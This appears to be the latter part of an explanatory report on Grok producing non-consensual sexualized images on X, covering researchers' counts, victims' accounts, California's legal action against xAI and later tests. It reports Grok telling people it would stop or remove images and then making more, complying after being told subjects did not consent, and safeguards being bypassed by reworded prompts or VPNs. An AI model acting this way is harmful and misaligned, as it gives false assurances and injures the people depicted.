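| CCDH (Engadget) | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 random images | Photorealistic people in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65% | 101 sexualized images (0.5%) | 3.0 million, including 23,000 of children |

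The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures, which classify 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 64.975%, as sexualized. Grok posted about 4.6 million images in the period, and the published results imply a total of roughly 4,621,300. Applying the sample percentage to that total gives 3.0 million sexualized images. For children, the sample count was 101, or 0.505%, which gives about 23,300 images.

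Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 231 on X. This matters little for the larger estimate, which sampling error could shift by only about 30,000 in either direction. But the estimate for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could widen that range. If the CCDH mistook ten adults for children, its estimate would be about 2,300 too high.

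Engadget reports that the group used an AI tool to classify the sample, while a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both accounts could be true if people checked the images the tool had flagged, but it is unclear how many they checked.

The New York Times and CCDH totals differ by 1.2 million, mostly because the CCDH considered a larger share of images sexualized. The newspaper counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while the CCDH included men and children and counted any photorealistic person in swimwear. The CCDH period was also two days longer, but applying the CCDH's 65% share to the newspaper's 4.4 million images gives almost 2.9 million, so the extra days explain only about 140,000 of the gap.

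Oh's result is harder to fit with the others because it has the highest share of sexualized images but the lowest daily number, about 160,000, compared with averages of 200,000 for the New York Times and 273,000 for the CCDH. Oh may have captured only part of what Grok posted, or the day Oh studied may have been quieter than average. Oh also compared Grok with the other top five websites for such content, which averaged 79 new undressing images an hour.

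AI Forensics' 2% covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, including 18-year-old adults, whatever they were wearing, so it is not the share of sexualized images of children. When Bouchaud checked this group by hand, he found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. The CCDH's share was about three times as high, but the CCDH used a wider definition and covered the busiest days.

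Two smaller counts measured different things. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December in the images it observed, an estimate Copyleaks called conservative. CIR counted requests, and in one hour on 7 January it found 1,625 requests to edit pictures of people, 72% of them pictures of women. Sexualized requests made up 98% of those about women and 66% of those about men. Requests about men more often aimed to humiliate. These percentages don't describe Grok's users as a whole because CIR searched for particular keywords.

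None of the large counts measured consent. The CCDH did not look at the requests, so its count of three million includes images of invented people made from text alone, and some users may have edited photos of themselves. Three million is therefore probably too high as a count of NCII on X, but it is too low as a count of all the sexual content Grok made, because it leaves out the app and the website. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who appeared to be minors.

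The totals also count images rather than people, so one woman could appear in dozens of edits. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people Grok users targeted.

### What the people in the images described

Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-medical student who asked Bloomberg not to publish her full name, had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day she found that two strangers had used Grok to alter it. One had removed her boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had made the image more revealing. "I felt hopeless, helpless and just disgusted," she said. She and her friends reported the images to X, which did not answer. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

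An influencer known as BBJess said websites had finally begun to remove earlier fake nudes of her when Grok started a new wave. It got worse after she criticized the images on X. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, said some users took her work as permission to sexualize her in ways she had never agreed to. One used her history of cancer to mock her. She tried posting a notice that she did not consent and blocking the Grok account, but neither worked. She told Bloomberg she couldn't leave X because her job depended on it.

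Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told PBS that Grok replied that it understood she did not consent and that it would stop. It then produced more images of her, and more explicit ones.

Bouchaud found that some of the targets were teenage girls who had posted their own photos and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina. Men then replied in the same thread with sexual requests, and Grok carried them out.

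As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Some images remained available through their direct web addresses even after the posts were deleted. CIR also saw users blame women for posting photos of themselves, including a wedding picture and a professional portrait.

These accounts come from people who chose to speak to journalists, so they can't show how common each experience was. But they show why the public replies mattered. On X, the images appeared under people's own posts, where their friends and followers could see them, whereas many victims of older nudify apps never learn that an image exists.

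### The Grok account's apology

The best-known admission in the affair came from the chatbot, in a post on the Grok account expressing regret for an image, made on 28 December, of two girls with "estimated ages 12-16" in sexualized clothing. The post called the image "a failure in safeguards" that had potentially broken US laws on CSAM, and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Many news outlets treated the post as a statement from xAI, according to Futurism's *Buck Stopper*. The company itself did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the images, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

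The post is weak evidence of what xAI knew. A chatbot writes text to fit the request, so a user who asks for an apology will usually get one, whether or not anyone at the company has investigated. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* makes this argument against the headlines about Grok's remorse. According to Gizmodo, a timeline of the same incident on the Grok account was also a response to a user's prompt. Nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's internal messages or incident reports, and it may have guessed the girls' ages from the picture.

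Grok's other promises give a further reason for doubt. Bloomberg found that the chatbot often apologized to people and said it would remove their images, but many of the images stayed up and Grok kept making new ones.

Statements by people are better evidence of what xAI knew. On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, so by then he at least knew of the accusation. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had encountered AI-generated CSAM at work, though that doesn't show what they told their managers. An investigator would need xAI's internal test results, user complaints and staff messages from 2025 to establish what the company knew before the images spread.

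## California's cease-and-desist letter to xAI

Bonta announced his investigation of xAI on Wednesday, 14 January 2026, about three weeks after the "Edit image" button appeared on X. California was the first US state to announce one, according to *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot* (Miller, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom called for an investigation the same day. He accused xAI of creating "a breeding ground for predators" in a post that Insurance Journal (2026) reproduces. Bonta said he wanted to determine "whether and how xAI violated the law", according to Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes*.

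Bonta sent the cease-and-desist letter two days later. His office is unlikely to have obtained xAI's internal records by then, and its press release on the letter relies on news reports. He cited reports that people were using images edited with Grok to harass public figures and ordinary users, and noted that xAI had used its "spicy mode" in marketing. His most serious claim was that Grok had "reportedly" produced photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

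The press release contains one statistic, apparently AI Forensics' finding that more than half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing. That category includes bikinis and underwear, so the statistic is little evidence of how many images were illegal.

### The three demands

Bonta demanded that xAI immediately stop:

1. creating, disclosing or publicizing "digitized sexually explicit material" of people who did not consent to it or who were minors when it was made
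2. facilitating those acts, or aiding and abetting them
3. creating images of anyone who is or appears to be under 18 engaging in or simulating sexual conduct, or helping others to create, distribute or publish them, including with AI

The letter also ordered xAI to preserve evidence. Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to keep relevant records anyway, and courts can penalize those that destroy them. These would include users' requests to Grok, the resulting images, safety test results and staff messages. xAI therefore had to remove illegal images from public view while keeping a record of how Grok had made them.

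xAI had until 5 pm on 20 January to confirm what it was doing. The press release gives the company five days, which is right if the day of the letter, Friday 16 January, counts as the first. Because of the weekend and a public holiday on Monday, xAI's lawyers had little more than one working day.

Bonta called the material "potentially illegal" and wrote that xAI "appears to be" facilitating its production. He also stated without qualification that the actions in his three demands violate California law, but he would still have to prove in court that xAI took those actions.

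### Civil Code section 1708.86

Of the four laws Bonta cited, section 1708.86 of the Civil Code fits the Grok images best. Its current text comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) (AB 621), which took effect on 1 January 2026, two weeks before the letter.

The section covers "digitized sexually explicit material", meaning any part of an image or video that was created or substantially altered by digital means and shows a real person nude or appearing to take part in sexual conduct. Nudity means visible genitals, pubic area or anus, or the nipple or areola of a female past puberty. Sexual conduct includes intercourse, masturbation, penetration with an object and sadomasochistic abuse. The depiction must also be realistic, which excludes cartoons.

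A person or company can break this law in three ways:

- by creating such material and intentionally disclosing it
- by intentionally disclosing material that someone else created
- by knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding or abetting, either of these

For the first two, the state must also show that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person in the image had not consented or was a minor. "Disclose" means to publish the material or make it available to the public.

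Consent requires a signed agreement in plain language that includes a general description of the sexual material. Posting a holiday photo on X doesn't meet this standard, and accepting X's terms of service almost certainly doesn't either.

AB 621 added the third type of liability, for those who help. It also allowed the attorney general and local prosecutors to sue without proving that anyone suffered actual harm. Previously, only the person depicted could sue. California Civil Liberties Advocacy, a lobbying group, opposed the bill over free speech, platform liability and the scope of enforcement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

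Grok users began making the images in December, before these changes took effect. For those images, Bonta would have to use the older version of the section through the Unfair Competition Law, which carries much lower penalties. But Grok's output rose about fourteenfold in the nine days from 31 December, so most of the images from the height of the scandal were made under the new law.

AB 621 is toughest on "deepfake pornography services", whose primary purpose is to create such material. Courts presume that the operator of such a service knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the operator produces a written agreement. Banning non-consensual images in the terms of service is no defense. Grok answers questions, writes code and makes ordinary pictures, so the presumption probably doesn't apply to it. Bonta could argue that spicy mode is a separate service, but people can also use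 it to make images of invented adults.

### The criminal laws

Sections 311 onward of the Penal Code are California's main laws on CSAM. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1831* (2024) extended several of them to AI-generated material. Section 311.2 makes it a crime to knowingly produce such material with intent to distribute it, or to distribute or exhibit it. Section 311.11 covers possession. In these laws, "person" includes corporations, so a prosecutor could in principle charge xAI itself.

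Prosecutors generally have to prove more if the child isn't real. If an image depicts a real person under 18 in sexual conduct, section 311.2 generally doesn't require the state to prove that it is obscene, except under its commercial distribution provision. If the image only shows what appears to be a minor, the state must prove that it is obscene. An image is obscene if, by statewide community standards, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

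In either case the defendant must know what the material depicts. The definition of sexual conduct comes from section 311.4 and includes exhibiting the genitals or the pubic or rectal area to arouse the viewer.

Section 647(j)(4) of the Penal Code covers intimate images of any identifiable person, adult or child. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 926* (2024), it applies to an adult who intentionally creates and distributes a realistic fake showing an intimate body part or certain sexual acts. The offense also requires that a reasonable person would believe the fake is authentic, that the distributor knows or has reason to know it will cause serious emotional distress, and that the person depicted suffers that distress.

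The distress requirement makes this section hard to use on a large scale. A prosecutor with 10,000 images would need evidence of how the person in each one reacted. xAI could also argue that nobody would have mistaken the edit for a real photo, because people who saw Grok's replies on X could often see the original photo and the request in the same thread. The civil law avoids the second problem because a disclaimer that the person did not take part is no defense.

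Bonta's fourth law, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), allows him to bring a civil case over violations of the other three.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code 1708.86 | The person depicted, the attorney general, or a city or county prosecutor | To the state: $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice. To the person depicted: actual damages, or $1,500 to $50,000 per work (up to $250,000 with malice), plus the defendant's gains |
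| Penal Code 311.2 (distribution) | Public prosecutors | For commercial distribution: two, three or six years in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both. For non-commercial distribution to adults: jail or prison, or a fine of up to $2,000 |
| Penal Code 311.11 (possession) | Public prosecutors | Jail or prison, a fine of up to $2,500, or both |
| Penal Code 647(j)(4) | Public prosecutors | Normally up to six months in jail and $1,000; up to a year and $2,000 for repeat offenses or if the victim is a minor |
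| UCL | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property, but without penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation |

A court cannot jail a company, and most of these criminal fines are trivial for one of xAI's size, so the criminal sections are probably more useful to Bonta as a basis for a UCL case than for a criminal prosecution.

### Which images the demands cover

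The table below applies the three demands to images that Grok posts publicly on X without the person's consent.

| Image | Demands 1 and 2 | Demand 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real adult in an ordinary bikini | No | No |
| Real adult in a see-through bikini | Probably | No |
| Real adult, nude | Yes | No |
| Real child, nude | Yes | Only if the image also shows sexual conduct |
| Real child in a sexual act | Yes | Yes |
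| Invented child in a sexual act | No | Yes |
| Real child in an ordinary bikini | No | Probably not |

If a user asks Grok to put a real, fully dressed adult woman in an opaque bikini, the result shows no nudity as section 1708.86 defines it and no sexual conduct, so the first two demands don't cover it. Section 647(j)(4) doesn't cover it either, because it requires the intimate body part to be uncovered or "clearly visible through clothing". xAI could therefore have obeyed all three demands and kept making the type of image that had started the scandal.

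Small changes to the picture can make it illegal. Many Grok users asked for transparent bikinis, which section 647(j)(4) expressly covers if the body part is clearly visible. The same image probably also counts as nude under the civil law, which requires only that the body part be visible. Some users also asked for images with sexual fluids. The civil definition of sexual conduct includes ejaculation onto the person depicted, so such an image might qualify even if she is clothed.

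For ordinary bikini edits, Bonta's best option is the UCL's ban on "unfair" practices, since he would not need to show that the image broke another law. He could argue that the harm to the women clearly outweighs any benefit of letting strangers digitally undress them to their underwear. That case would be less certain than one based on a specific statute.

Minnesota closed much of this gap with a 2026 law on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). A bikini edit that exposes any of these could break the law. It penalizes the company that provides the tool, whereas California's laws can also apply to users.

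A nude edit of a real adult is the clearest case under the first demand, at least on X, where the Grok account both makes and posts the image. The second demand covers xAI's role if a court decides the user was the real creator.

The law is much less clear about images from Grok's own app and website. The first demand is that xAI stop "creating" such material, but section 1708.86 applies only if someone both creates the material and discloses it to the public. If a user makes a nude edit in the app and never shares it, nobody seems to have broken that section. If the user posts it elsewhere, they have broken the law, and xAI is liable only if it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the act.

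This is a problem for the state because Grok typically refused to produce full nudity on X, while the Grok app and website produced far more explicit material. Disclosure may often be hardest to prove for the images that best fit the definition.

If Grok alters a photo of a real child to show a sexual act, all three demands apply, and the child's consent is irrelevant. If Grok invents the child, section 1708.86 does not apply because there is no real person to protect. The third demand still covers the image, but the Penal Code covers it only if it is obscene. The demand, as worded in the press release, is therefore broader than the law behind it.

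The hardest example is a picture of a child in a bikini, which none of the demands clearly covers. The third demand applies only to images of sexual conduct. A picture that focuses on a child's genital area might qualify even if the child is partly clothed, but an ordinary swimwear picture probably wouldn't. Yet in his press release Bonta described edits of children "in minimal clothing" as among the most alarming uses of Grok, and such images made up at least part of the researchers' counts.

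### Section 230

Bonta has not sued xAI, so the company has not had to file a defense in a California enforcement case. Its lawsuits and public statements elsewhere give a good idea of what it would argue.

One obvious defense is Section 230, the federal provision that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. If a user uploads a fake nude to X, the user is the content provider and X is usually protected. For Grok, the defense depends on whether an image generated by xAI's own model also counts as content supplied by someone else.

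xAI could say that it does. The user picks the photo and decides what to change, and Grok only carries out the instruction, much as photo-editing software would. The state would answer that the user supplied a clothed photo and that xAI's model made the naked body, which is the unlawful part. Federal courts in California ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes content illegal, a test they developed in a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com. Under that test the state seems to have the better argument, although xAI would point out that the user asked for exactly this result.

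Losing on this point would seriously damage Bonta's case. Section 1708.86 expressly doesn't apply to conduct that Section 230 protects. Relying on the Penal Code wouldn't help either, because Section 230's exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes. A UCL claim based on these laws would also fail.

In January 2026 it was unsettled whether a generative AI model is the creator of its output or only a host, as Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, reported. Courts have since ruled on related questions:

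- A court held that Section 230 protected X and xAI in a case over intimate images that users had posted. The plaintiff argued that the images were intellectual property, which Section 230 doesn't cover, but the court disagreed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.
- In *Bouck*, a judge let claims against a social media platform go forward on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that the decision doesn't bind other courts.
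- On 18 February a California state judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok under Section 230. That case is about features that allegedly addict children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

The first ruling helps xAI less than it seems to, because users supplied the images in that case. *Bouck* is closer to the Grok dispute. The TikTok ruling also helps Bonta because it suggests that a California court may let him challenge a company's product design, even when users supply much of the content.

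No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers images that Grok itself generated. A lawsuit that three Tennessee teenagers filed in a California federal court could test this, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. In a separate proposed class action in San José, the judge refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas, Law360 reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are valid.

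### The First Amendment

xAI has already made a free speech argument in court, against Minnesota's nudification law. It sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), the company objects that the definition of intimate parts includes parts of the body people routinely show in public. One of its examples is an AI-generated picture that Trump posted of himself, the vice president and several cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. xAI argues that the men's bare chests could make this political image illegal, News From The States reports.

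Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 4 September. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", and that xAI's delay in suing suggested it did not really fear irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left the free speech question for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

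On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos on hold while the xAI lawsuit continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order is a success for xAI, but it is temporary. California's courts don't have to follow it because the state is in a different federal circuit.

California's civil law is also easier to defend than Minnesota's. *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, by the legal scholar Kosseff (2026), describes a dispute over what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can punish it. Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, so a company can owe up to $500,000 per violation even if it didn't know about the image and wasn't careless. California requires at least that the company should have known, and that anyone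 who helped knew or was reckless. It also exempts material of legitimate public concern, political or newsworthy works, and constitutionally protected commentary. The swimwear picture would be legal in California anyway, because nobody in it is nude.

The narrow definition that leaves out bikini edits therefore also makes the law easier to defend in court. If Bonta used the UCL to challenge those edits, xAI could raise many of its Minnesota arguments against him.

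For images of children, the outcome again depends on whether the child is real. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that was neither obscene nor made with real children. California's legislature responded by banning images of invented minors only if they are obscene, and it declared that the First Amendment doesn't protect CSAM containing any image of a real child. The American Civil Liberties Union's California lobbying arm still opposed the 2024 bill unless it was amended, while Snap and the industry group TechNet supported it, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee.

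A court recently blocked much of California's law on deceptive election material, including AI-generated images of candidates. A guest on an MPR News (2026) program noted that the law had restricted political speech and thought a law on intimate images would be much easier to defend. That seems right, since a fake nude of a private person does a lot of harm and usually contributes nothing to public debate.

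### The user's role and xAI's knowledge

xAI consistently blames the people who request the images. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, the company blamed "bad actors" and said that "the individuals who do it should be prosecuted", according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*. It has also sued users whom it accuses of getting around Grok's safeguards.

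Users can be liable. Section 647(j)(4) covers anyone who "specifically requests" that another person distribute an illegal image, which is close to what a user does by tagging Grok in a public thread. But a user's guilt doesn't clear xAI, because AB 621 extended liability to those who help, and xAI went further by publishing the pictures from its own account on X.

xAI's better argument concerns intent. Section 1708.86 requires *intentional* disclosure, and no employee looked at an image before Grok posted it. The state could reply that xAI intentionally built a system that posts its output automatically. A court would have to decide whether that general intention is enough or whether the company must have meant to publish the particular image.

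The same problem arises in showing what xAI knew. In January, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Even if true, this doesn't show what he knew about nude edits of adults, or what anyone else at xAI knew.

Whether xAI could defend itself by claiming ignorance depends on which law the state uses. Under section 1708.86, a creator or distributor is liable if it should have known that there was no consent. Grok doesn't appear to collect the signed agreement that the law requires, so xAI would struggle to show that it reasonably assumed consent when strangers asked for edits of other people's photos. A company that only helped the creator or distributor is liable if it acted knowingly or recklessly, which is harder to prove. The state would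 have the most difficulty under the CSAM laws, because general awareness that Grok sometimes makes such images might not prove that anyone at xAI knew about a particular one.

There is strong evidence that xAI was generally aware of the practice from January 2026 on. News outlets had reported on it since May 2025, Musk publicly warned users about illegal content on 3 January, and Bonta's letter arrived on the 16th. Continuing to make the same kinds of images after that date would look reckless at best.

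The company's own enforcement record could also count against it. In its Minnesota complaint, xAI said it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national center that collects reports of child exploitation, leading to 244 arrests, according to News From The States. These figures show that the company acts on abuse, but they also suggest that it can detect a great deal of it. California would want to know when xAI gained that ability.

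### What 10,000 violations could cost

Suppose a court found that Grok had posted 10,000 nude edits of real adults on X after 1 January 2026, and counted each image as one violation. The UCL alone would bring penalties of at most $25 million. Section 1708.86 would bring far more:

- without malice, 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million
- with malice, 10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million

Malice includes "despicable conduct" with willful and knowing disregard for the rights of the person depicted, so Bonta wouldn't have to prove that xAI wanted to hurt anyone. Because remedies under section 1708.86 are cumulative, he could also seek UCL penalties, which could raise the totals to $275 million and $525 million. The higher total is about 0.2% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI.

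The amounts under section 1708.86 also appear to be fixed. The UCL sets a penalty of up to $2,500, so a judge can choose a much lower figure, while AB 621 entitles a winning prosecutor to $25,000 per violation. Constitutional limits on excessive fines would still apply. With less room to reduce the amount per violation, xAI would have a strong reason to dispute the number of violations.

AB 621 doesn't explain what one violation is. Imagine that the 10,000 images showed 2,000 people, that 4,000 users had requested them, and that Grok had posted them over 20 days. Without malice, the penalty would depend on the unit:

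| One violation per | Violations | Penalty under section 1708.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 10,000 | $250 million |
| User | 4,000 | $100 million |
| Person depicted | 2,000 | $50 million |
| Day | 20 | $500,000 |

Counting each image as a separate violation seems the most natural reading, because each act of creating and disclosing an image meets all the elements of the law. xAI could point out that victims' statutory damages cover all unauthorized acts "with respect to any one work" and argue that the state should not collect separate penalties for near-identical edits of one photo. The state could answer that the legislature used "work" for damages and "violation" for penalties, and presumably meant different things.

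The two sides would also disagree about which images qualify. Researchers counted millions of sexualized images, but many showed people in swimwear or underwear. If one in twenty of 10,000 such images met the nudity or sexual conduct test, 500 would remain and the penalty would fall to $12.5 million. Bonta would then have to show a lack of consent and some connection to California, such as a victim who lives there. His office could not realistically interview everyone depicted, so it would probably ask the court to accept a statistical sample, and xAI would challenge how the office drew it.

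### Where the investigation stands

Two months after Bonta's February interview, a Reuters article carried by The Star still listed California among the places with ongoing investigations. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the matter as "under investigation" from 16 January.

On 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued, the San Francisco news site SFist said it had seen no update on the California investigation since January (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). SFist overlooked the February interview, but Bonta had not announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to close the case. Nothing newer appears to have come out by early December.

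The attorney general's silence could mean that he is negotiating a settlement, still collecting evidence or waiting for a court to rule on Section 230. He has time for any of these, because section 1708.86 allows a lawsuit up to three years after someone discovers the image or reasonably should have. For images discovered in January 2026, he can sue until January 2029.

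## xAI's response and image generation for paying users

xAI and X had already announced their main restrictions on Grok's images when Bonta sent his letter on 16 January. On 9 January they limited some image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January they banned putting real people in revealing clothing and blocked such images where they are illegal. None of these steps covered every version of Grok.

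The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, a federal regulator that investigated both companies, distinguishes three versions:

- the @Grok account, which replies publicly in threads on X
- "Grok on X", a chatbot that users open through a tab on X
- standalone Grok, which has its own website and app

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), other people can see images from the tab, the website or the app only if the user shares them. The "Edit image" button appeared on pictures across X but sent users to the Grok website to make the edit, which they could then post on X. A limit on the @Grok account therefore did not disable the button.

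### The steps of 9 and 14 January

From 9 January, non-paying users who asked the @Grok account for an image got a message inviting them to subscribe, with a link to the purchase page. NBC News reviewed the account's replies that morning and found it had largely stopped making sexualized images of identifiable people. The Grok tab and the app, neither of which required payment, still generated images of people in swimsuits and underwear without their consent.

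X's safety team announced the other two steps on the evening of 14 January, the day Bonta opened his investigation. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The rule applied to all users, including paying ones, DW reported.

The next day, the Grok website readily made a picture of Musk in a bikini and would also remove the bikini, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*. Image generation still worked from a free account in the Grok tab. xAI had apparently ended free access on its website and app by 19 March, when it limited the image generator there to subscribers.

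| Step | @Grok account | Grok tab on X | Website and app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January: payment required | Yes | No | No |
| 14 January: no edits putting real people in revealing clothing | Yes | No | No |
| 14 January: blocking where the images are illegal | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| By 19 March: payment required | Already in place | Unclear | Yes |

The January steps focused on the public replies, the most visible part of the problem, but anyone could make an image privately on the website and then post it on X.

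### Blocking by location

X said it would stop all users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever that is illegal. In California, this may not have affected the most common type of image, because the state's laws on intimate images do not clearly cover an adult in an opaque bikini. X could follow its own rule and still let a Californian make that picture in the Grok tab.

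The block should have mattered most in Minnesota, where a nudification law that covers many bikini edits was in force from August until 2 October. It is unclear whether X blocked the images there.

Quartz noted that X had conceded that Grok could still make the images and that the limits might depend on the user's IP address, which indicates their rough location. People can often get around such a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed any step that reduces harm but objected that the protection came only after the abuse.

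A reasonable argument for blocking by location is that laws differ and a worldwide ban would also stop lawful pictures, such as political satire. But X had just adopted a worldwide ban for the @Grok account, so it evidently considered one acceptable there.

### Arguments over the paid limit

X defended limiting image generation to paying users as an "extra layer of protection" that would help identify people who used their accounts to break the law or X's policies and hold them accountable. Subscribers usually provide payment details, which are harder to fake than a username. Charging also discourages people who only want to join a trend.

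The British prime minister's office said the change turned "an AI feature that allows the creation of unlawful images" into "a premium service". Rankin reported that Virginia argued in its November lawsuit that users went on making the images and that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". Futurism noted that Grok could still undress people on command.

Both sides probably overstated the effect of the limit, because for the first two months people could make the same images for free on the website and app. Anyone who wanted to stay anonymous could use those, which weakens X's argument about accountability. Virginia's claim is also weaker for those months, since few people would subscribe for something they could get free elsewhere. Her claim fits the period after March better, when the website and app also required payment.

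Virginia would also need evidence that people subscribed in order to make these images, since a subscription includes other features. The purchase link is some evidence of this, because it shows that xAI responded to image requests, whatever they were for, with an offer to sell access. Subscription records from the days after 9 January would show how many people accepted the offer. In California's case, that figure could help a court decide how much profit xAI should surrender.

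It is also hard to tell how much the limit to paying users reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% before X announced its rule on the evening of 14 January. This drop is more likely to have come from xAI filtering requests before the announcement than from the paid limit. Charging users should reduce images of all kinds, and there is no obvious reason why it would cut the *share* of sexualized ones by four fifths. What NBC News saw on the morning of 9 January also suggests that filtering had started before the announcement.

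### The Reuters test

Reuters journalists tested Grok under the new rules in two rounds, on 14–16 January and 27–28 January. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes the test in detail.

Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented scenarios in which the photos belonged to friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edits.

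In the first round, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, Grok produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes to xAI's policies or randomness. Chance can't be ruled out, because a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. Across both rounds, Grok complied with 74 of 98 prompts, or 76%.

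One reporter asked Grok for a picture of a friend's sister in a purple bikini and added, "I didn't ask her permission to do this". Grok made it. A reporter in London uploaded a photo of a male colleague, described him as shy and said the requested picture was for an office joke. After Grok complied, the reporter said the man had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent. Grok then made two pictures of him in a small bikini, covered in oil. It kept making pictures even after the reporter said the man had seen them and was crying.

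Grok returned a message saying the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. Other failed prompts got no response, a generic error message or pictures of different people who seemed to be AI-generated. Some of the failures may therefore not have been deliberate refusals.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time and usually warned against non-consensual content. This is strong evidence that a developer could have blocked these requests with the technology of early 2026, since the prompts did not disguise what they asked for and often said that the person had not consented.

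The Reuters test has limits as evidence for California. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce either, so many of the pictures probably fell outside the state's specific laws on intimate images. The prompts were also deliberately provocative, so 76% is not an estimate of how Grok treated ordinary requests. The @Grok account was no longer producing images in public on the same scale. Reuters showed that Grok would still sexualize a real person against their stated wishes, but the failure X had said it fixed was a different one.

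### Later checks and what Grok permits now

Another test after the January changes found that Grok still undressed men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). Engadget concluded that the safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests but creative wording could get around them. If the safeguards worked better for women than for men, that may have raised the Reuters success rate, because most of the reporters were men. Reuters did not give separate results for men and women.

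In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. Grok had put the women in towels, sports bras, skintight Spider-Woman outfits or bunny costumes, according to a passage quoted by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. Many of the women were pop stars or actors. The count is not comparable with the figure of thousands an hour from early January, because NBC News reported only what its journalists found and did not estimate a total.

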